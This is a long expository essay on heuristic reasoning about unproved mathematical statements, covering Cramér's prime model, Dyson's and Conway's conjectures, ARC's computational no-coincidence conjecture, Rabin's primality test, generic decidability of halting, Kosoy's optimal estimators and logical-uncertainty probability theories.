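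Helmut Maier found a less obvious failure in 1985. The interval from x to x + (ln x)³ should contain about (ln x)² primes, and in Cramér's model the percentage error tends to zero as x grows. Maier proved that for the actual primes, the count is too high by at least some fixed percentage for infinitely many x, and too low by at least some fixed percentage for infinitely many others. The cause is again small divisors. A large prime cannot be a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or any other small prime. Just after a number that all the small primes divide, those multiples fall in a fixed pattern, which can leave more or fewer possible primes than average.

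According to Christiano and colleagues, who cite the number theorist János Pintz, mathematicians usually trust Cramér's model only for "global" questions, and they decide informally which questions those are. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone who repairs the model by adding proven properties of the primes, and treats the primes as random in all other respects, could reach any conclusion by choosing which properties to add. This is one reason they are looking for heuristic estimators, algorithms that would weigh such arguments by fixed rules.

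### Statements that may be true for no reason

In 2005 the physicist Freeman Dyson answered a survey about what people believed but could not prove. *A Challenge From Dyson* (2014) reproduces his answer. Dyson wanted a statement that was true, unprovable and simple enough for a non-mathematician, and he proposed that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. For example, 131,072 is a power of two, but its reversal, 270,131, is not a power of five.

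Dyson put the chance of an exception at less than one in a billion, if the digits of large powers of two behave as if they were random. The calculation is short. The reversal of a power of two with d digits also has d digits, because no power of two ends in 0. There are 9 × 10^(d−1) numbers with d digits, of which at most four are powers of two and at most two are powers of five. This allows at most eight coincidences, each with a chance of 1 in 9 × 10^(d−1). Powers of two above a billion have at least ten digits, so the total chance is at most

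8/9 × (1/10⁹ + 1/10¹⁰ + 1/10¹¹ + …) = 80/81 × 1/10⁹.

Smaller powers of two need checking directly. Every power of five after 5 itself ends in 25, so its reversal begins with 52. The only power of two below a billion that begins with 52 is 2^19, or 524,288. *More on Testing Dyson's Conjecture* (2014) notes that its reversal, 882,425, is 25 × 35,297 and so not a power of five.

This argument depends on the assumption that the digits act randomly. In *The Trevisan Award and the Decimal Digits of Powers of 2*, Aaronson (2026) shows that the digits at both ends of a power of two are far from random. For any string of digits, some power of two begins with it, and the last few digits repeat in a cycle. The digits in the middle pass every standard test of randomness, but nobody can prove much about them. Even in base 3, according to *Ternary Digits of Powers of Two* (2025), nobody knows whether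 all strings of a given length become equally common as the powers grow, though calculations up to 2^1,000,000 suggest that they do. One reader of *A Challenge From Dyson* objected that Dyson gave no argument that the digits act randomly in the way he needs. Another pointed out that 2 × 5 = 10, which might connect the powers of two and five in base ten.

Dyson also argued that his statement can't be proved. A proof would have to use some non-random property of the digits, and if the digits are random there is no such property. He noted that the argument fails for powers of three. Reversing the digits of a multiple of three gives another multiple of three, and no power of two is a multiple of three, so there is a one-line proof that reversing a power of two never gives a power of three.

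The second claim is much less well supported than the first. Aaronson points out that Fermat's last theorem also seemed almost certain on statistical grounds for n ≥ 4, but Andrew Wiles proved it by an unrelated method, connecting the equation to elliptic curves and modular forms. Someone may find an equally unexpected proof of Dyson's statement, although Aaronson finds it very hard to see how. Proving Dyson's second claim would also settle the first, because, as with Goldbach's conjecture, a proof that the statement is independent would show that it is true.

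The mathematician John Conway (2013) made a more general argument in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*. He considered a rule that replaces 2k by 3k, 4k + 1 by 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 by 3k − 1. Starting at 8, it gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. Each number has exactly one predecessor, so the sequence also runs backwards. Conway asked whether the sequence from 8 ever returns to 8.

If large numbers are equally likely to be even or odd, half the steps multiply by about 3/2 and the other half by about 3/4. The numbers double about every twelve steps on average, and they grow at almost the same rate going backwards. Conway followed the sequence in both directions until it passed 10^400. He thought it obvious that it would never return to 8, and called such statements "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious".

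Conway also thought a proof was unlikely. However far one follows the sequence, there remains a tiny chance that its forward and backward parts will meet at some enormous number. Without a structural reason why they cannot meet, he saw no starting point for a proof. He added that the proportion of published proofs containing errors is far greater than this chance.

Conway had a theorem about some problems of this type. In one of his games, a player keeps multiplying a number by the first of 24 fixed fractions that gives a whole number. For any consistent set of axioms, there is a starting number from which the game never reaches 1 but the axioms can't settle whether it does. The proof works by making the game search for a contradiction in the axioms. Nobody has shown that the sequence from 8 performs such a search, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Conway acknowledged that he had no proof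 that his question was unsettleable, and proposed that this claim was also unprovable.

A statement can have a proof even if the heuristic argument for it leaves a small chance of an exception, as with Fermat's last theorem. A sequence can also depart from its expected average growth for many steps. In the sequence through 82, Conway found a stretch of 227 steps in which the numbers shrank by a factor of more than 75,000, where he had expected them to grow by a factor of about half a million. He admitted that this "casts some doubt" on the probabilistic arguments, though growth was much more regular over 200,000 steps.

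### How many conjectures have heuristic support

To estimate how widely such arguments apply, Christiano and colleagues examined a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find an argument they thought convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures, and that an expert could probably do so for more than 90%. Cramér's model justifies about 30%, and the kind of reasoning used for Fermat's equation justifies about 6%. The rest need arguments specific to each conjecture.

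They warn against taking these figures too seriously. The people proposing the method also judged whether the arguments were convincing, with no formal standard to limit their bias. They also couldn't measure how often someone could find an equally convincing argument for a false conclusion. A high success rate means less if the method can support almost any conclusion, and for open problems nobody yet knows which conclusions are false.

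### Why mathematicians believe unproved statements

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) asks where mathematicians' confidence in unproved statements comes from. He notes that they need such judgements for their work because they constantly have to decide which statements are worth trying to prove and when to give up on an approach.

Computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. The philosopher Alan Baker argued that this adds little to mathematicians' confidence, partly because almost all numbers are far larger. Gowers finds stronger evidence in tables of how many ways each even number is a sum of two primes. He compares these counts with an improved version of the random model, which first discards numbers with small divisors and then chooses among the rest with a higher probability. The model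 predicts, for example, that even multiples of 3 have about twice as many representations as other even numbers of similar size. Its formula agrees remarkably well with the tables. This is more impressive than a list of confirmed cases, because the model makes many precise predictions, any of which could have failed.

Mathematicians are similarly confident that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. They can't even prove that its digits are not all 0s and 1s from some point on. Gowers reasons that any bias would need a cause, and that almost any cause he can imagine would have a visible effect within the first million digits.

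Gowers considers a possible counterexample to this reasoning. The number e^(π√163) has twelve 9s after the decimal point, which makes it look like a whole number, but the pattern then stops. Advanced number theory explains both why it is so close to a whole number and why it is not exactly one. For the digits of π to be biased, however, a pattern would have to begin after trillions of digits that show no sign of it, and he finds it very hard to imagine what could cause that.

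Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that "if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. In his view, mathematicians who call a statement probable are judging whether there is likely to be a reason for it, more than whether it is true. He applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements. It is compatible with Dyson's view that some statements are true for no reason. An exception to Dyson's example of such a statement would be a coincidence, so the absence of exceptions needs no special explanation.

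A heuristic argument can give a reason to believe a statement without proving it. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. There is a heuristic explanation for this, but the known proof assumes strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

### A computational version

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025, turns the idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. In a reversible circuit, every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so one can always recover the input from the output. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

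To choose a random circuit, one can use n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three bits, each layer assigns the 3n wires to its gates at random, and each gate is a random choice among the 8! reversible operations on three bits. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, called the verifier, that receives a circuit C and a string of advice and satisfies two conditions:

- For every circuit C that has property P, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
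- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice makes V accept.

Property P is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit acts like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each has a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The expected number that do is 2^n, and the chance that none does, as P requires, is about e^(−2^n). For n = 10 this is less than 1 in 10^444. Some circuits still have the property, such as the one that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture implies that every such circuit has some feature, identifiable from short advice, that most random circuits lack.

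V may also accept some circuits that lack property P. If a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, it has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%, and V may accept it on that basis. The advice is then a heuristic argument that shows why the property might hold without proving it. Aaronson's limit applies to explanations that never support a falsehood, so it doesn't rule out such a verifier.

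The main argument for the conjecture compares the number of circuits with how unlikely the coincidence is. In comments on the conjecture, Jacob Hilton explains that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so we should expect about ten of them to have a feature with a 1% chance, and those ten need no explanation. But the number of circuits of polynomial size grows far more slowly than e^(2^n), so we should not expect even one of them to have property P by chance.

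Simpler cases also provide some evidence. According to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, researchers at the centre generated small circuits with the property and found that each had an obvious structure responsible for it. They also proved a similar principle for graphs with surprisingly many triangles, but considered that setting too simple to be very informative.

One weakness is the assumption that random reversible circuits behave like random rearrangements. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes the conjecture that no efficient test can tell them apart as "wide open", since proving it would prove that P ≠ NP. The results in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) cover only a limited number of inputs at a time, whereas the calculation above involves 2^(2n) at once. Hilton thinks it very likely that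 few random circuits have property P, a much weaker claim, but says that the centre would have to abandon its own conjecture if that claim were false.

Another objection comes from complexity theory. A single input can show that a circuit lacks property P. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever counterexamples are easy to check, their absence also has a short proof. Most complexity theorists believe this is false, as do the researchers who proposed the conjecture. They rely on the fact that V has to reject only 99% of these circuits, not all of them, so it only has to notice that a circuit is unusual in a relevant way. Another of these researchers says in the same discussion that many theoretical computer scientists think even this weaker conjecture is false.

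One commenter doubted that surprising facts always have short explanations, even heuristic ones. Gödel showed that some short theorems have enormously long proofs in a given system, and the commenter expected any system of heuristic arguments to have a similar problem. Many facts about simple programs may have no explanation shorter than running the program. Hilton replied that the conjecture covers only coincidences too extreme to be explained by the number of cases, not ordinary facts like these. This narrows the claim but doesn't show that all the remaining cases have short explanations.

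*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves, under an additional assumption, that if the conjecture is true with 99%, it is also true with any other percentage below 100, at least among circuits that lack the property. Its author is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

The centre's researchers care whether the conjecture is true because they hope to explain the behaviour of neural networks, and the same intuition makes them confident that explanations exist. But the conjecture may be very hard to settle. It is true if NP = coNP, so refuting it would prove that NP ≠ coNP and hence that P ≠ NP. The researchers suspect that, if the conjecture is true, it cannot be proved even in set theory, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having property P by chance.

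## Answers with a bounded chance of error

A heuristic argument may overlook some structure, and nobody can prove how likely that is. For some questions, however, some procedures give an answer without proving it, but have a proven limit on their chance of error. The best-known example tests whether a number is prime.

### Testing for primes

Michael Rabin published the test in 1980, building on work by Gary Miller. To test an odd number n, the algorithm writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd, and picks a random number a from 1 to n − 1. It raises a to the power d, then squares the result s − 1 times, keeping only the remainder on division by n at each step. If n is prime, either the first of these s remainders is 1 or one of them is n − 1. This is because, when n is prime, a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 by Fermat's little theorem, and 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave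 remainder 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite, and a is called a witness to this.

For n = 91, n − 1 = 90 = 2 × 45, so the test checks only the remainder when a^45 is divided by 91. For a = 2 the remainder is 57, so 2 is a witness and 91 is composite. For a = 9 the remainder is 1, so 9 is not a witness. Of the 90 possible choices of a, 72 are witnesses. The test shows that 91 is composite without finding its factors, 7 and 13.

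Rabin proved that for every odd composite number, at least 3/4 of the possible choices are witnesses, so a random choice fails to be a witness with probability at most 1/4. If an agent declares a number prime after ten independent random choices yield no witness, it is never wrong about a prime, and it mistakes any given composite number for a prime with probability at most 4^−10, which is less than one in a million.

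If a number is composite, the probability that it passes ten tests is at most 4^−10, which is less than one in a million. Haim Gaifman pointed out that this does not put the same bound on the probability that a number is composite given that it has passed ten tests. To calculate that, we also need the probability, before any tests, that the number is prime.

Suppose that this prior probability is 1/1000, which is about right for a random number with 434 digits. Among a million such numbers, about 1,000 are prime, and all of these pass. Of the 999,000 composite numbers, an average of at most 999,000 × 4^−10, or about 0.95, pass. So the probability that a number that passes is composite could be as high as

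0.95 / (1,000 + 0.95) ≈ 0.00095,

or about one in 1,050. This is a thousand times larger than the tempting answer. After fifty passes, the same calculation gives at most 8 × 10^−28. The prior still makes the result about a thousand times larger than 4^−50, but both figures are now so small that it hardly matters. How many passes are worth making depends on what they cost and what a mistake would cost.

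The prior depends on where the number came from. If an opponent supplies only composite numbers, a number that passes is composite with probability 1, even after fifty tests. Rabin's bound still holds in this case, so any composite number the opponent supplies has less than a one in a million chance of passing ten tests, as long as the opponent can't predict the agent's random choices.

### Random choices and random questions

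Suppose that an agent always uses a = 2 instead of choosing a at random. It will be right about most numbers, since the smallest odd composite number that passes is 2,047. But it will always be wrong about 2^67 − 1, the number that Cole factorised. 2^67 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2^67 − 1, and so does any power of 2 whose exponent is a multiple of 67. Here d is 2^66 − 1, which is a multiple of 67, so the number passes however many times the agent repeats the test. An agent that chooses a at random has at least a 3/4 chance on each attempt of finding that the number is composite.

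Both agents rarely make mistakes, but in different senses. On every question, the random agent has a low chance of error over its own coin flips. The other agent has a low error rate across questions, but that rate depends on how the questions are drawn. An opponent who knows its method can choose a question it gets wrong, such as one about 2^67 − 1.

Primality can be tested without risking either kind of error. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test that never errs, though Rabin's is much faster in practice. A bounded chance of error would be more valuable for the halting problem, which no program can solve, but coin flips can't provide a bound that holds for every program. Suppose a procedure that flips coins was right about each program with probability at least 2/3. A computer could run it on all sequences of coin flips, adding up the probability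 of each answer until one total exceeded 1/2. That answer would be correct, so the computer would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible. The only remaining option is a procedure that is right about most programs.

### Machines that fall off the tape

For one common type of machine, this is surprisingly easy. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider Turing machines with n states and a head that moves along a tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. The tape has a left end, where the head starts, but no right end. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next, possibly a halt state. If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, but this does not count as halting.

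A machine can never halt if no entry in its table leads to the halt state, so such machines are easy to classify without running them. A table has 2n entries, and each avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1). The chance that all of them do is (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which tends to 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows.

Hamkins and Miasnikov's procedure settles far more cases. It runs the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or repeats a state, which takes at most n steps. The procedure reports whether the machine halted or fell off, and gives no answer if a state repeated. The answers it gives are always correct, and the share of n-state machines for which it gives one tends to 100% as n grows.

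The procedure works because most of these machines fall off the left end of the tape almost immediately. As long as a machine keeps entering new states, each table entry it uses is new and equally likely to move the head left or right, so the head follows a random walk from the left end of the tape. Half of all machines fall off on the first step. About 92% of such walks fall off within 100 steps, and by a theorem of George Pólya, the probability of falling off eventually is 1. If n is large, a state is very unlikely to repeat in the first 100 steps, so nearly all machines fall off before they repeat a state or halt.

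In the terms of *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015), halting is "almost decidable" for these machines, because a computer can recognise a set containing nearly all of them and decide which machines in that set halt. But this has very little bearing on programs anyone would want to run. The result also depends on the tape. If the tape is infinite in both directions, the head cannot fall off, and Hamkins and Miasnikov can guarantee answers only for the 13.5% of machines that never mention the halt state. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) leaves open whether a similar result holds for such tapes, and the question was still open when Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) wrote *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*.

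### The error that remains for other languages

Nancy Lynch had already shown in the 1970s that the answer depends on how programs are listed. According to Valmari's *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013), she considered testers that never give a wrong answer but may decline to give one. Some tester settles almost all programs in one listing, while every tester fails to answer for almost all of them in another. In a third listing, every tester's failure rate repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 100%, but some tester's also repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0.

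Valmari illustrates the trick with an invented language called SpaciousC++. A program whose first half is all spaces runs as ordinary C++, and any other program halts immediately. Every C++ program has an equivalent in this language, but a tester can tell whether nearly all programs halt by checking for the spaces. Valmari describes such cases as "an anomaly stealing the result". Counting every string of characters as a program has a similar effect, because most strings don't compile.

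To exclude these tricks, Lynch considered listings into which programs from any other listing can be translated without becoming much longer. For these listings, every tester fails on a fixed positive share of programs once the programs are long enough.

In 2005 Sven Köhler, Christian Schindelhauer and Martin Ziegler studied testers that always answer but may be wrong. They considered languages in which, for every program, some fixed share of all programs of each sufficiently large length do the same thing. Valmari shows why a tester that guesses whether programs halt on their own code keeps making errors in such languages. As in Turing's proof, some program does the opposite of the tester's guess about it. The tester is also wrong about every other program that halts on the same inputs. These programs make up a fixed share of all long programs, so the tester is wrong at least that often.

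The share in this argument depends on the tester, so a better tester might have a smaller share. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler proved that there is a single error rate that every tester exceeds at infinitely many lengths, but that for any positive error rate, some tester falls below it at infinitely many lengths. A good tester's error rate must therefore keep rising and falling as programs get longer. It is hard to say whether this applies to familiar languages, since Valmari tried to find out whether C++ programs have enough equivalents and could not.

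How often a tester must fail also depends on the exact question. In a language that ignores everything after the end of a program, most long files consist of a short program followed by junk. If we ask whether programs halt without any input, a tester with a table of the correct answers for short programs can fail on less than 1% of files at every length. Such a table exists, but writing it down would require solving the halting problem for those short programs. If we instead ask whether each program halts when given its own file as input, the junk becomes part of the input and the table no longer helps. Every tester then fails on at least some fixed share of programs at infinitely many lengths.

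Bienvenu and colleagues give a cleaner version of these results using optimal machines. A machine here is an interpreter that runs strings of bits as programs. It is optimal if it can produce any other machine's output with a program at most a fixed number of bits longer than that machine's. For an optimal machine, any algorithm for predicting which programs halt has an error rate that stays above some positive level for all sufficiently large program lengths, counting missing answers as errors.

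The proof depends on how much information the number of halting programs contains. Let H be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. If we knew n and H, we could run all these programs until H of them had halted, and we would know that the others never will. We could then find a string that none of them outputs. If we could specify H in far fewer than n bits, this procedure would be a program of fewer than n bits that outputs that string, which is a contradiction. Now suppose an algorithm errs on at most one program in 2^d. The number of programs it classifies as halting is within about 2^(n−d) of H, so about n − d more bits are enough to correct the count. This specifies H in about n − d bits, plus a few for d, which is possible only if d is small.

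As with Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler's languages, there is a single level that every algorithm's error rate exceeds infinitely often, but for any given level, some algorithm's error rate falls below it infinitely often. Such an algorithm uses a number just below the largest share of programs that halt at infinitely many lengths. At suitable lengths, it runs all the programs until that share has halted, then guesses that the rest never will. The number exists, but no general method finds it. An algorithm that may decline to answer but must never be wrong can do equally well for some optimal machines but not for others.

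Coin flips don't remove the error if we average over both the flips and the programs. But Bienvenu and colleagues describe a procedure that uses coin flips to set how long it runs the programs of each length. With positive probability, its error rate comes arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many lengths. Different sequences of flips do well at different lengths, so the average error at any one large length stays well above zero.

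None of these procedures is safe against an opponent, because anyone who has a tester's code can write a program that does the opposite of what the tester guesses. Valmari notes that no single program defeats every tester, since we can always add the correct answer for that program to the tester. But the opponent can then write a new program that defeats the improved tester, and the process can repeat forever.

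### Programs that halt late

The trial-and-error procedure for the halting problem guesses "never halts" while a program is still running. Bienvenu and colleagues calculated how long we have to run the programs of an optimal machine so that few of these guesses are wrong. To ensure that at most about one program in 2^k halts later, we have to wait roughly as long as the longest-running halting program of k bits takes, apart from small corrections to k. No computable function of k bounds this time, so we can't calculate in advance when to stop.

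In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay show how to compute, for any k and any program length, a time T such that a program of that length still running at T has a probability below 2^−k of ever halting. They assume that running times follow some computable probability distribution. Any such distribution gives very little weight to times beyond some computable limit, so late halting is improbable whatever the program does. Valmari explains the result the same way. The result is about the assumed distribution, and no computable distribution describes how long randomly chosen programs actually run before halting.

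Calude and Stay defend their assumption by showing that late halting times are rare. The time at which a program halts has a short description, because one can run the program and count the steps, whereas most large numbers have no short description. A program with N bits that runs for more than about 2^(2N) steps can therefore halt only at a small minority of later times. But at most 2^N programs have N bits, so they halt at no more than 2^N different times. The rarity of these times among all numbers is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that a program that is still running is unlikely to halt.

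Calude and Stay suggest using such thresholds to assess conjectures that a single counterexample would refute. On one natural machine, the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has 3,484 bits, and the one for the Riemann hypothesis has 7,780. They recognise two difficulties. We could make the threshold tiny by designing a machine on which a one-bit program tests the conjecture, so the choice of machine has to be "honest". The threshold also grows exponentially with program length, and for Goldbach's conjecture it would be more than 10^2,000 steps, which no computer could ever carry out.

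### The best estimate an efficient algorithm can make

When no useful bound on error is available, an agent might still want to know that no other efficient method would do better. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) introduces this idea with a bet. You are walking with a friend when a car passes with the number plate 7614829. The friend bets that the number is composite and offers you odds of ten to one. You can't tell in your head whether it is prime, but you can see that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime, and ruling out those divisors multiplies the chance by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4. The chance that the number is prime is then about 24%, or 22% with Kosoy's rounding, and you need only 9% to break even. You take the bet and lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

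The estimate seems reasonable even though the number was never anything but composite. Kosoy makes this precise by considering a whole class of questions instead of a single number. Let L be the set of questions whose answer is yes, and let χ(x) be 1 if x is in L and 0 otherwise. For each size k, let D^k be a probability distribution from which the questions x are drawn. An estimator P takes k and x, runs in time polynomial in k, and returns a number that we can read as the probability that x is in L. P is optimal if, for every rival Q that also runs in polynomial time,

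E[(P(k, x) − χ(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − χ(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions drawn from D^k. In the basic version, ε(k) must eventually be smaller than 1/k^d for every d, though it may depend on Q.

An algorithm minimizes its average squared error by giving calibrated probabilities. Suppose it can't tell certain questions apart, and the answer is yes for a share p of them. If it gives each a probability q of yes, its average squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p.

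An optimal estimator can still be very inaccurate, because optimality guarantees only that no other efficient estimator does noticeably better. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, which nobody has proved, one can construct yes-or-no questions about their inputs that no efficient algorithm answers noticeably better than chance. For these questions, an estimator that always returns 1/2 is optimal, with an average squared error of 1/4.

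Optimal estimators share several properties with ordinary probabilities. For example, among questions that receive an estimate of about 30%, the answer is yes for about 30%, provided such questions are common enough and the algorithms may use enough advice. Advice is an extra string that may depend on the size k but not on the question. If the estimates were systematically too high, another estimator could use advice to lower them by the right amount, so the original would not be optimal. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also differ very little on average, so it makes sense to speak of the probability that an efficient reasoner should assign.

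Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator exists for every problem of this kind if algorithms may use advice whose length grows like the logarithm of k and of the time available. The advice is the best program of the permitted length, and the estimator runs it. This covers even undecidable problems, but then no computer may be able to find the advice. The theorem also uses a weaker standard for ε, which has to be small only in a weighted average over time limits. A rival estimator with polynomially more time may do better at some limits, but it can't do much better at most of them, because the error of the best program can fall only so far before it reaches zero.

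For some problems, an estimator can find a suitable program by itself. This requires an efficient way to generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. For example, multiplying two random primes is much easier than factorising the result, so one can generate many products while already knowing whether the smaller factor of each ends in 1. Kosoy's estimator generates such a sample and tries every program up to a certain length on it, with a time limit. It then applies the program with the smallest squared error to the question it has to answer. The estimator needs no advice if the sample can be generated without any.

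Other problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose the answer is the same for all questions of size k, but no efficient algorithm can work it out. One bit of advice for each size is then enough to answer every question correctly. Kosoy shows that an estimator that is optimal among algorithms without advice must also match algorithms that use a fixed number of bits of advice. It would therefore have to be almost perfect on this problem, which is impossible.

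All these guarantees hold on average over a distribution, for sufficiently large k. They do not apply to any particular number plate, since a rival could have the answers to finitely many questions built in. In Kosoy's story, the friend has no special talent for arithmetic and has probably never seen the car before. If the friend had factorised the number and offered the bet only because it was composite, the estimate of 24% would be useless.

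The estimator has some protection against a weaker opponent, who draws questions from the original distribution and discards some by an efficient rule. If the rule keeps a large enough share of the questions and the algorithms are allowed enough advice, the estimator remains optimal on the remaining questions. It may still do badly if the opponent keeps only the hardest questions, but no efficient algorithm would do noticeably better on them.

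## Probabilities for mathematical sentences

Kosoy's estimators give probabilities for questions that come from a known distribution, but Goldbach's conjecture does not come from one. An agent that wants a credence in the conjecture also needs credences in many related sentences, such as "the conjecture holds for every even number below 10^30". These credences should be consistent with one another, but no program can meet the standard theory of probability's requirements for consistency.

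### What coherence requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives three axioms for the probabilities of sentences. No probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and if A and B are logically incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, extend this to a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic. Credences P are coherent with T if they satisfy two conditions:

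- P(A) = 1 for every theorem A of T.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever T proves that A and B are not both true.

It follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A). If T proves that A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B), because A and "not B" are then incompatible, so P(A) + P(not B) cannot exceed 1.

If a program stops, Peano arithmetic can verify its run step by step, so a coherent agent is certain of the output of every finite computation, however long. Only independent sentences can have credences between 0 and 1. Gaifman proved in 1964 that coherent credences always amount to a weighted mixture of the complete, consistent extensions of T. For example, an agent that gives credence 0.99 to the consistency of Peano arithmetic puts 99% of the weight on extensions that contain the consistency statement. Garrabrant and colleagues describe coherence as the state of knowledge a reasoner might reach by thinking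 forever.

Aaronson's version of Rosser's theorem gives another short proof that no program can compute such credences. Suppose a program could calculate P to any desired accuracy. For any other program q, let A be the sentence "q stops and accepts". If q stops and accepts, T proves A, so P(A) = 1. If q stops and rejects, T refutes A, so P(A) = 0. We could therefore calculate a close estimate of P(A), guess "accept" if it is above 1/2 and "reject" otherwise, and be right about every q that stops and accepts or rejects. But no program that always answers can do this. The proof uses hardly anything about probability, and it shows that no computable rule can separate all the theorems from all the refutable sentences.

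### Giving up one rule at a time

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), by the philosopher Ian Hacking, responds to Savage's problem of betting on a remote digit of π. In the usual theory, a sentence is possible unless it contradicts logic. For Hacking, a sentence is possible for a person who does not know it is false, and people need not know everything that follows from what they know. Before computing the digit, someone can therefore regard both 3 and 8 as possible. Credences have to add up only for sentences the person knows to be incompatible.

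Hacking gives up the rule that every logical truth has probability 1. This makes the theory much easier to obey, but it also means that a lazy agent can satisfy it with very little reasoning. Someone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, may never have inferred B, and the theory allows them to have a low credence in B.

Good allowed probabilities to change as a result of thinking, not only when new evidence arrives, and called this dynamic probability. For instance, the rules of chess determine whether a position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw with perfect play. A player may put White's chance of winning at 70%, then at 20% after ten minutes of analysis, without observing anything new. Good required two sentences to have equal probability only once the agent has seen that they are equivalent. He left open how much a given amount of analysis should change a probability.

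The philosopher Daniel Garber approached the subject in 1983 through a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity implies the observed rate, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But the observation already had probability 1, so by Bayes' rule it could not raise the probability of anything. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, calls this the problem of "new explanation of common knowledge", though most philosophers call it the problem of old evidence.

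Garber's answer was that Einstein had learned a logical fact, namely that general relativity (G) implies the observation (E). To represent this, Garber added sentences of the form "A implies B" to the agent's language. The agent is omniscient about "and", "or" and "not", but treats each new sentence as a unit with no internal structure, like "it is raining". One rule gives these sentences some of their meaning:

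P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

Garber requires an agent that is sure of A and of "A implies B" to be sure of B. But he lets the agent have any credence in "A implies B" itself, so he gives up the rule that a genuine implication has probability 1. Suppose an agent's credence in G is 0.2, and it gives "G implies E" a probability of 0.6 if G is true and 0.3 if G is false. Learning that G implies E raises its credence in G to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or 1/3.

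Garber showed that credences can behave in this way, but his rule does not require them to. If the agent is already certain of E, the equation holds whatever its other credences are. The rule also does not ensure that "A implies B" means implication, since it still holds if we read the new sentence as "A and B".

### Proofs inside a finite set of sentences

It may seem simpler to make the agent respect only those implications that have short proofs. This fails even if "short" means a single step. Suppose a proof derives M from L and "L implies M". To respect that step, the agent's credences must satisfy

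P(M) ≥ P(L) + P(L implies M) − 1.

If L and "L implies M" both have credence 1, then so must M. Every proof starts from axioms, which have credence 1, and continues in single steps. An agent that respects every one-step proof is therefore logically omniscient, because it must give every theorem credence 1.

In 2004 Gaifman proposed limiting the sentences that may appear in a proof instead of its length. At any time the agent considers a finite set S of sentences, and its credences form what he called a local algebra. Slightly simplified, the conditions on sentences in S are:

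- P(A) = 1 if A has a proof whose lines all belong to S.
- P(A) ≤ P(B) if B has a proof from A whose lines all belong to S.
- P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if some proof whose lines all belong to S shows that A and B are not both true.

Certainty in a proof's premises can no longer always be carried through to its conclusion, because the proof may contain lines outside S, and the agent has no credences in those. Because S is finite, the agent can also work out everything that follows within it.

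For example, let C be the sentence that 2^67 − 1 is composite, and F the sentence that Cole's two factors multiply to 2^67 − 1. If S contains only C and its negation, the agent may have any credence in C, such as 0.6. Suppose it then adds F and the lines needed to prove C from F. If its credence in C stays at 0.6, its credence in F can be 0.1 but not 0.7, because F implies C within S. If it also adds the lines of the multiplication, S contains a complete proof of F, and both credences must rise to 1.

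Gaifman gives up a single set of credences that covers all sentences. An agent's credence in a sentence depends on what else the agent is considering, and the conditions don't say which sentences to consider or which of the permitted credences to choose. The forum post *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* suggests that the agent choose its credences by proving what it can in the time it has, then spreading its probability evenly over the combinations of truth and falsehood it hasn't ruled out.

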